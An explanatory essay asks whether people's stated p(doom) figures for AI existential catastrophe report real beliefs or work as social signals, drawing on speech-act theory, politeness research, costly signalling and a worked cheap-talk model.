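# Whether stated p(doom) figures are credences or social signals

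## What p(doom) is, and two ways to read a stated figure

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another outcome from which humanity never recovers. In March 2024 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gave his as 99.999999%. A month later press reports said that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his under 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. If both figures report degrees of belief, Yampolskiy thought humanity had a one in 100 million chance of avoiding catastrophe and LeCun thought it had a better than 99.99% chance, though both could read the same research. But Yampolskiy may have chosen his figure to express alarm, and LeCun may have made the asteroid comparison to dismiss the question. Whether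 it makes sense to average, check or dispute such figures depends on whether people state them to report a belief or to send a message.

### History of the term

The suspicion that people state p(doom) figures for their own benefit dates back to the earliest known use of the term. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler, in a comment on LessWrong (a forum for the "rationalist" community, whose members like to put probabilities on their beliefs), wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". One reason he suggested was attention-seeking, since the astronomer Martin Rees had attracted notice by putting a probability of 0.5 in a book. (Rees was writing about the survival of present civilisation, not human extinction.) A year later Tyler added a financial motive, because an organisation that raises funds to prevent doom gains from a high estimate.

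According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, p(doom) began as an inside joke in that community. *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) still introduced it as something people had once considered a dark joke. The term stayed mostly inside the community for more than a decade. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, began to warn publicly of AI's dangers.

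The idea reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Benthall (2026) also remarked on the timing in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds before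 take-off. This is a reporter's impression, unsupported by a survey, but it would explain how the same sentence could seem routine to colleagues and cause panic elsewhere.

### The spread of public figures, and what they refer to

By November 2026, at least 39 prominent people had a public p(doom). Thirteen were at 50% or higher, and four were below 1%, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%. More than half had given a range or a bound instead of a single number, and some of these exclude very little. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are both listed at "above 0%", which is compatible with 99%. Their accompanying words conveyed more than the figure. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully". These 39 people are not a representative sample of expert opinion, because interviewers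 seek out people with striking views.

Much of the spread comes from speakers answering different questions.

| Speaker | Figure | What the speaker attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grady Booch, software engineer (2023) | about 0% | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner |
| "15", founder of the website 15.ai (2026) | under 1% | Human extinction from AI by 2100, allowing for efforts to prevent it |
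| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist (2026) | 5–50% | Depends on the definition of doom; AI need only play a causal role |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher (2023) | about 20% | Human extinction as a result of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, same essay | about 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
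| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher (2026) | 50% | Only if someone creates superintelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy (June 2024) | 99.9% | Within the next hundred years |

Speakers differ most over which event they mean. Doom is in the eye of the beholder, as Scribner (2026) put it in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, made a distinction that many speakers omit. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Their existential category includes extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. This partly answers Benthall, who had asked what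 outcome could possibly be "similarly bad" to extinction. It also shows how wide a range of outcomes "doom" can cover. Christiano's two figures, given on the same day, differ by 30 points, and a newspaper headline used the 50%.

People can therefore give different p(doom) figures even when they expect the same outcome. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several events that the term can refer to, and a reader's reply adds an invented exchange. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI. Bob agrees that this will probably happen, but he takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. Their real disagreement, which can't be seen from the figures, is that Bob accepts the loss of power for the sake of progress.

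A figure's time span can also change when it is repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later reported it as "by 2030", cutting ten years to about four. The time span can make a large difference to the estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

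Then there are conditions. Let A stand for "someone builds highly advanced AI" and D for "doom". If AI can cause doom only when A is true, then

P(D) = P(A) × P(D given A).

Someone who shares Irving's 50% for doom given superintelligence, and thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds it this century, has an unconditional p(doom) of 20% for the century. That person could honestly answer "what's your p(doom)?" with either 50% or 20%. An estimate can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. One reader, replying to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objected that p(doom) might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts, and that a single number makes the risk look like a constant of nature. The word "doom" adds to this impression because it suggests fate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* pointed out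 that a listener can take the phrase to mean the probability that humanity is already doomed, when speakers usually mean only the probability that a catastrophe happens.

### Credence, coherence, calibration, speech act, signal

A *credence* is a person's actual degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman can choose between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 70 of them red. If she has no preference, her credence in rain is 0.7.

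A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance and no rain 50% would be incoherent, because the two have to add up to 100%. For p(doom), coherence means that nobody can give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe over the same period and under the same conditions, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

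*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

A *speech act* is what a speaker does in saying something. Someone who says "The step is icy" to a man carrying a tray is both describing the step and warning him. A *social signal* is an act that shows an audience something about the person performing it, whatever else it conveys. For example, wearing a football scarf shows strangers which club the wearer supports, but not the result of the club's match.

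### The two readings

On the credence reading, a stated p(doom) is a report of belief. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, a person with a p(doom) of 20% believes that an AI-caused existential catastrophe is 20% likely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers treats probabilities of doom this way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) restricted the event to extinction by AI and reasoned that if mathematicians could lower its probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. This calculation makes sense only if the figure is meant as a probability rather than a show of loyalty.

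On the signal reading, a stated figure mainly gives the audience information about the speaker. King called p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that members of a group use to recognize one another, and wrote that many people had begun to use a high number to mark themselves as insiders or to start a conversation. He labelled the post "complete speculation", drawn from arguments on Twitter, so it is a participant's testimony rather than a measurement. Low figures may also be signals. Booch's oxygen comparison, taken literally, means a probability too small to write out, but it makes more sense as an expression of contempt for the question. A number stated mainly to show concern, contempt or allegiance is an *expressive figure*.

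A *strategic figure* is a number chosen for its effect on what the audience believes or does. Harford illustrates this by retelling an old story about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first invited the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, an answer that could protect him whether or not he believed it.

A sincerely reported hunch is still a credence, though possibly a poor one, so the common complaint that p(doom) figures rest on weak evidence does not help decide between the two readings. Shendruk called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner reported that Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from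 parish records that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, a figure that anyone could check. These criticisms concern the quality of the evidence, whereas the signal reading claims that something other than the speaker's belief mainly determines the number.

The readings come apart in what they lead one to expect.

| What varies | If figures report credences | If figures are social signals |
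|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Same event, same answer; a wider event gets a higher number | Answers follow the tone of the words more than the event they describe |
| Audience | Colleagues, reporters and legislators hear the same number | The number shifts with what each audience rewards |
| Group | Differences shrink among people who know the same evidence and arguments | Members stay close to their group's number, whatever they have read |
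| Choice of value | Figures fall wherever beliefs fall | Figures bunch at conventional values |
| Payment for accuracy | Little change | Figures become less extreme and groups move closer together |
| New evidence | Figures move in step with it | Figures stay put until the group moves |
| Conduct | Bets, savings and careers fit the number | Conduct fits it mainly where others can see |

None of these tests cleanly separates beliefs from social signals. Apart from figures under 1% and above 99%, nearly every number the 39 people gave is a multiple of five (the programmer Vitalik Buterin's 12% is a rare exception), but honest people with vague beliefs also round. Differences between groups are also ambiguous, since people often join a group because of what they already believe. Payment may make a careless respondent think harder without exposing any insincerity. Changes over time don't settle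 much either. Dan Hendrycks went from about 20% to over 80% in the two years to December 2023. During that time ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and he became director of the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce these risks, so the change fits either reading. Policy views are weak evidence too. In a debate on superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark gave over 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave under 0.1%, and the policies they favoured differed accordingly. We would expect this equally whether they were acting on their beliefs or being loyal to their sides.

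Between March and June 2024, Yampolskiy's stated p(doom) went from 99.999999% to 99.9%. Read as credences, these figures imply that his estimate of humanity's chance of survival rose 100,000-fold in three months. They could also both be emphatic ways of saying that doom is almost certain. He gave a time span, a hundred years, only for the June figure. If the March figure assumed a different span, that could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 100,000.

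Both readings can be true of one figure, because a credence is a state of mind, a speech act is something a person does, and a signal is something an audience picks up. A researcher who believes that doom is 20% likely may say so to a senator in order to warn her, knowing that colleagues will approve. A figure can also be both strategic and sincere. Someone with Christiano's beliefs could tell a reporter he wants to calm 20% and one he wants to alarm 50%, and hold both credences, because the two figures refer to different outcomes.

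## What a speaker can do by stating a probability

Suppose a researcher tells a senator, "My p(doom) is 20%." The encyclopedia article *Speech act* traces the theory that philosophers use to analyse such remarks to lectures J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs. The *locutionary act* is uttering words with a particular meaning, here that the researcher's probability of AI catastrophe is 20%. The *illocutionary act* is what she does in uttering them, such as reporting an estimate or warning the senator. The *perlocutionary act* is what she brings about by uttering them, such as frightening the senator, making the senator laugh or prompting a hearing.

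People's reactions to a figure are a poor guide to what the speaker was doing by stating it. They can be frightened by a calm report or bored by a warning, so the alarm over Hubinger's 10% doesn't show that he was trying to cause alarm.

Harford lists everyday uses of predictions, most of which are effects on listeners. Predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League starts a conversation. Other predictions win attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, who forecast the American economy in the early twentieth century, built his reputation by advertising the forecasts that came true. Nobody could advertise a correct forecast of human extinction, so any reputation gained from a high p(doom) has to come beforehand, from people who like the number.

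Harford also lists improving decisions, which is the purpose of traffic and weather forecasts. He wonders whether swapping p(doom) estimates does this, and recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast world demand for computing power. They gave little thought to whether laptops and games consoles would supply it, so even with an accurate forecast they would not have known what to build. Similarly, a senator given only a figure of 20% would not know which danger to legislate against. Still, a speaker could have any of the purposes on Harford's list and believe the probability they state.

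### Searle's five classes

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Austin's successor John Searle classified illocutionary acts mainly by their point, meaning what the speaker is trying to do. He also asked what state of mind the speaker expresses in each kind of act, because a speaker who lacks it is insincere.

An *assertive* commits the speaker to the truth of something, and she is sincere if she believes it. "My p(doom) is 20%" is an assertive when a researcher says it to a colleague who has asked for her estimate. A *directive* is an attempt to get the hearer to do something, and the speaker is sincere if she wants it done. The same sentence can be a directive when the researcher says it to a senator who is about to vote on an AI bill and they both know how the researcher hopes the senator will vote. A *commissive* commits the speaker to a future action, and she is sincere if she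 intends to carry it out. The sentence isn't normally a commissive, but it would be if the speaker ran a laboratory and had promised to halt training once her estimate reached 20%.

An *expressive* conveys a feeling about something, as when a father looks at his baby and sighs, "my p(doom) is 20%." In Searle's definition, the speaker takes the facts for granted. Someone who apologises for stepping on your toe, for example, isn't trying to inform you that he did. A purely expressive p(doom) would likewise presuppose that AI is dangerous, which people dispute. Most expressive figures therefore also assert something, if only that the danger is large or negligible.

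A *declaration* makes something true by saying so, as "You're fired" does, and it usually needs an institution that gives the speaker authority. People can't set their own credences by announcing them. The nearest case is a committee chair who says "we'll take p(doom) as 20%" to set a working probability, which members accept for planning whether or not they believe it. Searle pointed out that an umpire who calls a player out can be lying, because the umpire is also stating a fact, but someone who declares war can't be. The chair can't be lying about her credence either, since she hasn't claimed to have one.

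Searle illustrated another difference between these acts with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list while a detective writes down everything he takes, and the two lists end up identical. If the detective had written "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he could correct his list. The shopper couldn't fix the mistake by changing his own list, because his job was to make the shopping match it. Someone who states a p(doom) to report a credence uses the number like the detective's list and changes it when the evidence changes. When the speaker is demanding action, the number is more like the shopper's list, and if nobody acts, the speaker will think the world needs correcting rather than the number.

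### Is the probability part of what is said?

Searle observed that "I guess Bill stole the money" and "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money" make the same claim with different strength. Some philosophers think "probably" works like "I guess" and weakens only the speaker's commitment, while others think it changes the claim itself.

Stephen Toulmin held that someone who says "it will probably rain" commits himself to rain, but guardedly. He opened *Probability*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, with a story about a boy so afraid of making a false statement that he added "perhaps" to everything. When his mother called out to ask if it was him, he answered, "Yes, Mama—perhaps." The boy had no doubt who he was, so his "perhaps" protected him from blame without reflecting any uncertainty. On Toulmin's account, honesty requires a speaker to stand behind a claim as far as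 his words suggest. This fits "doom is probable" better than "doom is 20% likely", since someone who says the latter expects doom not to happen. Toulmin's treatment of "possibly" is more help here. *On Understanding "Probably" and Other Modal Qualifiers* explains that, on his view, calling something possible means saying that it deserves consideration. This is close to what Altman conveyed with "above 0%" and "big enough to take seriously".

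Huw Price agreed that "probably" leaves the claim unchanged, but he tied the word to belief instead of caution. In his Cambridge thesis, *The Problem of the Single Case* (1981), he argued that "there is a 74% chance that q" is a *partial assertion*. An ordinary assertion passes a full belief from speaker to hearer, and a partial assertion passes on a partial one. For the hearer to end up as confident of q as the speaker is, she must think him sincere, trust his judgement and believe that she has no better evidence herself. That last condition often fails among people who follow AI closely, which may be one reason they can exchange figures for years without adopting each other's.

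Price distinguished partial assertion from *guarded assertion*, in which a speaker who is practically certain pretends to be less sure. A researcher who was nearly certain of doom but told the senator 20% to avoid sounding like a crank would be making a guarded assertion, because she would be reporting a degree of belief she didn't have.

Peter Geach and Searle raised an objection to views of this kind. Consider the argument "If doom is 20% likely, governments should regulate AI; doom is 20% likely; so governments should regulate AI." Someone who states only the first premise hasn't asserted doom, even partially. Yet "doom is 20% likely" has to mean the same thing both times, or the conclusion doesn't follow. So its meaning can't simply be the act a speaker performs by saying it on its own. Price devoted a chapter of the thesis to answering this objection. In a later article, *Does 'probably'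 modify sense?* (1983), he returned to the question in the title and answered no.

Seth Yalcin tried to keep what was attractive in this position while giving probability words a meaning that still works inside an "if" clause. On his view, "doom is 20% likely" fits some states of credence and not others, and the rules for "if" and "not" operate on that fit. A speaker who says it expresses her state of credence without describing it, much as a wince expresses pain without describing it. Sarah Moss went further and made the probability part of the content. On her view, the speaker asserts a set of probability measures, each of which is a complete assignment of probabilities to events. For "doom is 20% likely", the set contains every measure that gives doom a 20% probability. People can believe, assert and even know such contents, as they can ordinary facts.

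People treat "my p(doom) is 20%" and "mine is 2%" as a disagreement, although taken literally each statement only describes its speaker. Price's discussion suggests an explanation. He noticed that "I partially assert" also sounds like a remark about oneself, and compared it with "I promise", which people use to make a promise rather than to describe themselves. "My p(doom) is" may work the same way. The choice between "I am" and "it is" can still affect the number. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, described a study in which people would say "I am 70% certain" that a competitor would win a race but "it is 60% certain" that the same competitor would win. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, also found that speakers used the "I" form more often for higher probabilities.

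On all of these accounts, a man who says 20% when his credence is 2% is being dishonest. If the sentence describes his credence, he has lied about his own mind. Moss would say that he has asserted something he doesn't believe. For Price and Yalcin, he hasn't misdescribed anything, but he is insincere because he isn't in the state his words express. Toulmin would fault him for offering the claim more support than he is prepared to give.

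These accounts differ more over an honest guess. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, and if this rule covers the probabilistic contents Moss describes, someone who says "20%, but I'm guessing" breaks it. On Price's or Yalcin's account she has done nothing wrong, provided the guess matches her credence. Hinton avoided the difficulty in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, where he called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He defended other people's right to hold the number without quite asserting it himself.

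### How listeners take a stated probability

A speaker can't control how people hear her, whether or not she is sincere. Politeness theory, which comes from linguistics, holds that people soften bad news to protect "face", their own and each other's public self-esteem. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) gives the example "Your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you", where "possibly" softens the news rather than expressing doubt. The paper also cites a count of American speech in which 39% of probability words served to protect face.

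In one experiment, 810 people in France imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions are about equally common there. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. On average, the best match was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Sixty per cent of participants thought the doctor had said "possibly" about deafness out of tact, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. The average for deafness was 74% among participants who thought the doctor was being tactful about it, compared with 55% among those who thought the doctor was uncertain. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was simply uncertain in both cases, the averages were nearly equal, at 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

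Participants chose their own interpretation, so some may have first thought deafness likely and then attributed the "possibly" to tact. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, addressed this by varying whether the speaker was blunt or tactful. They also used numerical probabilities, such as a 50% probability that the listener's stocks would lose value. Across four experiments, listeners took even exact figures either as plain estimates or as attempts to save face, and their interpretation affected how they judged the risk. But in five experiments, Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012), in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*, found that listeners most often thought the speaker was trying to avoid blame for a wrong prediction.

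Speakers sometimes understate a risk to be tactful or to avoid blame. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% risk in two scenarios, one in which the friend's used car might break down and one in which his shares might lose value. For each, they picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were tact or avoiding blame. In the shares scenario, 47% of the blame-avoiders and 26% of the tactful speakers chose a phrase below even odds, compared with 6% of those who only wanted to inform. In four of the 264 answers, people instead exaggerated the risk to be "better safe than sorry".

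Whether speakers shade a probability up or down depends on whether the news is good or bad. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2013), participants who were told to be tactful lowered their stated chance of a burglary but raised their stated chance of finding a good cheap car.

Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. In *Politeness and the Communication of Uncertainty when Breaking Bad News* (2023), Clelland and Haigh had people write letters as a medical specialist, either to a patient or to the patient's family doctor. The writers softened bad news for patients by signalling that it was coming, but they didn't add words such as "possibly", and the softening didn't change what readers took the letter to mean. Choosing from a list of seven probability phrases may have led the American participants to express through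 probability the tact that they would normally express another way.

If the results for numbers carry over to p(doom), a senator who suspects the researcher of tact or self-protection will take 20% to mean something higher. Tact is the less likely suspicion, because an AI catastrophe would also kill the speaker, whereas a broken-down car is bad news only for the listener. Avoiding blame is a more plausible motive, and it could push the number up or down, because a researcher can look foolish for raising a false alarm and negligent for failing to warn. Teigen also observed that politeness favours mild language, while warning the public of a grave danger may need strong language. A listener who knows only the number can't tell which of these pressures affected it.

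### Tests for identifying the act

We can learn more by questioning the speaker. Searle noted that "I state that p but do not believe that p" sounds wrong even though it isn't a contradiction. If a speaker means their figure as an assertion, "my p(doom) is 20%, but I don't think doom is 20% likely" sounds wrong in the same way. A speaker who could comfortably add the second half wasn't asserting the figure. Further questions follow from the sincerity conditions and from Anscombe's two lists.

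| Question | Report of a credence | Warning or demand | Show of feeling or allegiance | Number chosen for effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would count as a lie? | Having a clearly different credence | Seeing no danger, or not wanting the action | Not having the feeling or loyalty | Having a different credence and hiding it |
| How does the speaker answer "do you really believe that?" | With reasons, a range or a definition of doom | "Enough to want this stopped" | "I mean I'm terrified", or "I mean it's nonsense" | "Yes", whatever the truth |
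| What would make them withdraw it? | New evidence or a better argument | Someone dealing with the danger | A change of mood or of company | The number no longer working on the audience |
| Would "very worried" do as well? | No | Usually, if the demand is clear | Yes, or "not worried at all" for a low figure | Only if it had the same effect |

Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. If he had said only that he was "very worried" about both, readers would not have known that he thought one much more likely than the other. Yampolskiy's figures add little, because he could have called both outcomes "almost certain".

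Asking "do you really believe that?" mainly catches people who never meant the number literally, because a careful strategist would give the same answer as an honest person. Withdrawal is harder to fake because it happens over time and in view of others, but speakers can escape this test by being vague. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory, on which people use vague language so that they can take back a meaning if challenged.

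A speaker who gives a precise probability of "doom" can still deny what she seemed to mean, because the word is vague. Under pressure, she can say that she only ever meant a loss of control. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* notes that such loopholes are most useful in situations of conflict. It therefore helps to ask which event the speaker means before asking what would change the number.

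Testing whether a speaker would swap the number for words can also mislead. Teigen reported that listeners tend to treat numbers as a sign of expertise, so a speaker might refuse to trade 20% for "very worried" because 20% sounds more authoritative, rather than because the exact value matters to her. A better test is to offer her a different number. If she would have been just as happy to say 10% or 40%, her answer of 20% conveyed little about how likely she thinks doom is.

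### Several acts in one sentence

One utterance can perform several of these acts. Searle's example was warning, which can tell the hearer a fact ("I warn you that the bull is about to charge"), tell him what to do ("I warn you to stay away from my wife"), or do both. Someone who protests also does two things, expressing disapproval and asking for change. Price denied that a speaker who says "it is probable that q" both partially asserts q and fully asserts something about probability, but he accepted that an utterance can in general perform more than one act. Ordinary speakers also mix their purposes. Sirota and Juanchich made participants choose a single reason, but acknowledged that people could intend to be both informative and tactful.

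So the researcher can report her credence, warn the senator and urge her to vote for the bill, all by saying "my p(doom) is 20%". The warning depends on the report, because it would lose most of its force if the senator found out that the researcher's credence was really 2%. The father sighing over the cot is different, because his dread would be just as real if he had never considered whether the number should be 20% or 10%. Whether a figure with several uses still reports a credence depends on whether the speaker would have given a different number if her credence had been different.

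## How a number can work as a social signal

A senator who hears a researcher say "my p(doom) is 20%" can't check whether the researcher believes it. Saying the number takes no effort, and the researcher may have a stake in the next vote. Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have asked more generally why anyone should believe a message from a sender who could gain by misleading them.

### Costly signals

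Biologists reserve the word "signal" for something that exists because it changes others' behaviour to the sender's benefit. *Signaling*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts signals with cues, such as an injured deer's limp, which helps a wolf spot easy prey but doesn't benefit the deer. A stated p(doom) can also be a cue. If someone says 60%, colleagues may guess that he reads LessWrong, even if he wasn't trying to show it and gains nothing by it. So a survey that found higher figures among LessWrong readers wouldn't establish that they use those figures to show membership.

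In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals stay honest because they burden the signaller. A peacock's tail is heavy and easy for predators to spot, so only a strong bird can survive with a large one. *Maynard Smith revisited* cites an experiment with blue jays in which honest signalling lasted while signals were a heavy burden and disappeared when the burden was light.

The economist Michael Spence had applied similar reasoning to job applicants two years earlier. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $200,000, and diligent students would endure the tedium of earning it for $100,000, while lazy students would want $300,000. Only the diligent students would enrol, so employers could treat a degree as proof of diligence even if the graduates had learned nothing. If both kinds of student found it equally tedious, either all of them would enrol or none would, and employers would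 learn nothing from the degree. The burden of sending a signal therefore makes it reliable only if that burden is greater for people who lack the quality being signalled.

Saying "90%" takes no more effort than saying "2%", so any penalty has to come from how people react. An employee of an AI company may anger her employer by giving a high figure, and a campaigner may lose friends by giving a low one. People who say 90% to friends who also say 90% face no penalty, and giving even an unpopular figure is a far smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Coxon did.

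Accepting ridicule for a number may also show loyalty to a group rather than make the speaker more credible about AI. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Daniel Williams explored the hypothesis that groups embrace beliefs outsiders find absurd because doing so shows commitment to the group. On this hypothesis, someone who announces 99.9999% on the radio, or 0% to a room of worried experts, shows that he will put up with mockery for his side. Listeners learn how loyal he is without learning whether he is right.

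### Cheap talk and the two-message result

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that can be sent without effort or penalty and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the speaker and the audience want somewhat different things, the speaker in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the senator thinks the researcher's credence in doom is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The senator wants to act on the true credence. The researcher, as the senator knows, wants the senator to act as if it were 0.1 higher, perhaps because she thinks politicians are complacent. If the senator took exact figures at face value, a researcher with a credence of 0.2 would say 0.3. The senator would learn to subtract 0.1, so the researcher would have to say 0.4, and exact figures would soon be useless.

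Rougher messages can survive. Let the researcher say "low" if her credence is below some cutoff *x* and "high" if it is above. A senator who hears "low" knows only that the credence lies between 0 and *x*, and does best to act on the midpoint, *x*/2. After "high", the best choice is the midpoint of the upper interval, (1 + *x*)/2. For the cutoff to hold, a researcher whose credence is exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two messages. She wants the senator to act on *x* + 0.1, so that value has to be equally far from both midpoints:

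(*x* + 0.1) − *x*/2 = (1 + *x*)/2 − (*x* + 0.1)

The left side simplifies to *x*/2 + 0.1 and the right side to 0.4 − *x*/2, which gives *x* = 0.3. The senator acts on 0.15 after "low" and on 0.65 after "high".

Neither side gains by departing from this arrangement. A researcher with a credence of 0.25 wants the senator to act on 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low". A researcher with a credence of 0.35 wants the senator to act on 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she says "high".

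A third message won't fit on the scale. By the same indifference condition, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the researcher's lean, which comes to 0.4 here. Even if the lowest interval had almost no length, the next two would need about 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale. If she leaned by only 0.02, five messages would fit, with cutoffs at 4%, 16%, 36% and 64%. If she leaned by 0.25 or more, nothing she said would convey any information.

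The researcher also loses from this. If both sides measure their losses by squared error, her average loss is about 0.041 with two messages, and it would be 0.01 if she could commit to stating her true credence. She therefore has reason to want a reputation for candour. The two-message arrangement isn't guaranteed either, because a theorem in lecture notes from Columbia University implies that there is always another stable outcome in which the audience ignores everything. For example, if a senator has decided that all p(doom) figures are hype, researchers have no reason to choose theirs carefully, and the senator may then be right to ignore them.

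If the senator thinks a speaker wants listeners to act on a figure ten points too high, then 62% and 88% both mean only "above 30%". For an investor who wants the audience to act on a figure ten points too low, the cutoff is 70%. The investor's 5% then means only "below 70%", while 80% from the same person would mean "above 70%", a much narrower range. In both cases, the message that goes against the speaker's interest is more informative.

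The model leaves out some things that help honest speakers, such as the researcher's own dislike of lying and colleagues who remember what she said last year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme and talk in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie as the other. Most conversations about p(doom) probably fall between the two. Audiences also have to guess which way a speaker leans. The model's result is a good reason to distrust the second digit of a figure from someone with an obvious interest, but it doesn't apply to a speaker who only wants the listener to know what she thinks.

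### Beliefs that are themselves signals

In the cheap-talk model, the researcher knows her own credence and chooses what to say about it. Other theorists think social rewards can shape the belief itself.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?*, compared beliefs to clothes, which keep people warm and also show off their taste, wealth and loyalties. Appearance matters more in milder climates. Beliefs likewise both guide action and make an impression on others. Hanson expected accuracy to matter most where mistakes hurt the believer and few people are watching, as in engineering projects. He expected the impression to matter more for beliefs about large elections or abstract scientific questions.

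For most people, estimating p(doom) is like voting in an election. Extinction would be terrible, but one person's mistaken estimate hardly affects whether it happens, so the mistake does that person little harm, while friends react to the number immediately. The head of a laboratory who has to decide whether to halt a training run has more reason to be accurate, but also has more people watching.

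Hanson thought that people usually can't keep an accurate belief in private while stating a fashionable one, which he compared to wearing an undetectable parka under a bikini in the Arctic. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams pointed out that liars have to keep track of their lies and probably feel inauthentic. Believing the fashionable thing avoids both problems. Econlib (2018), a review of *The Elephant in the Brain* by Hanson and Kevin Simler, similarly said that the best way for oppressed people to convince an oppressor that they love him is to love him sincerely.

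A p(doom) figure can work as a social signal without anyone planning it. Williams argued in *Socially adaptive belief* that people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for holding those beliefs. A new employee whose colleagues put p(doom) at 30% could drift towards that figure without thinking it would make her popular.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser holds that some beliefs are signals in the strict sense biologists use. He set out this view in "Beliefs as signals" (2017), and *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* (Funkhouser, 2021) describes how such beliefs could arise. His definition requires that evolution, culture or a person's own learning shaped the belief to carry information that others detect and respond to. In his example, an American who denies climate change shows that he is a Republican, and like-minded people may trust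 him more for it. A belief about the quickest way home from work doesn't qualify, because people rarely discuss or display such beliefs. P(doom) is a better candidate because people ask each other for it.

The philosopher Trip Glazer objected in *Are beliefs signals?* (2018) that beliefs cannot be signals, because signals must be perceptible and beliefs are not. Funkhouser replied that a signal need only be detectable. The dispute matters less for p(doom), because listeners can hear the number and infer the belief. But they can infer it only while most speakers mean what they say. If everyone knew that the figures had nothing to do with belief, stating one would no longer convince a group that the speaker holds the belief it rewards.

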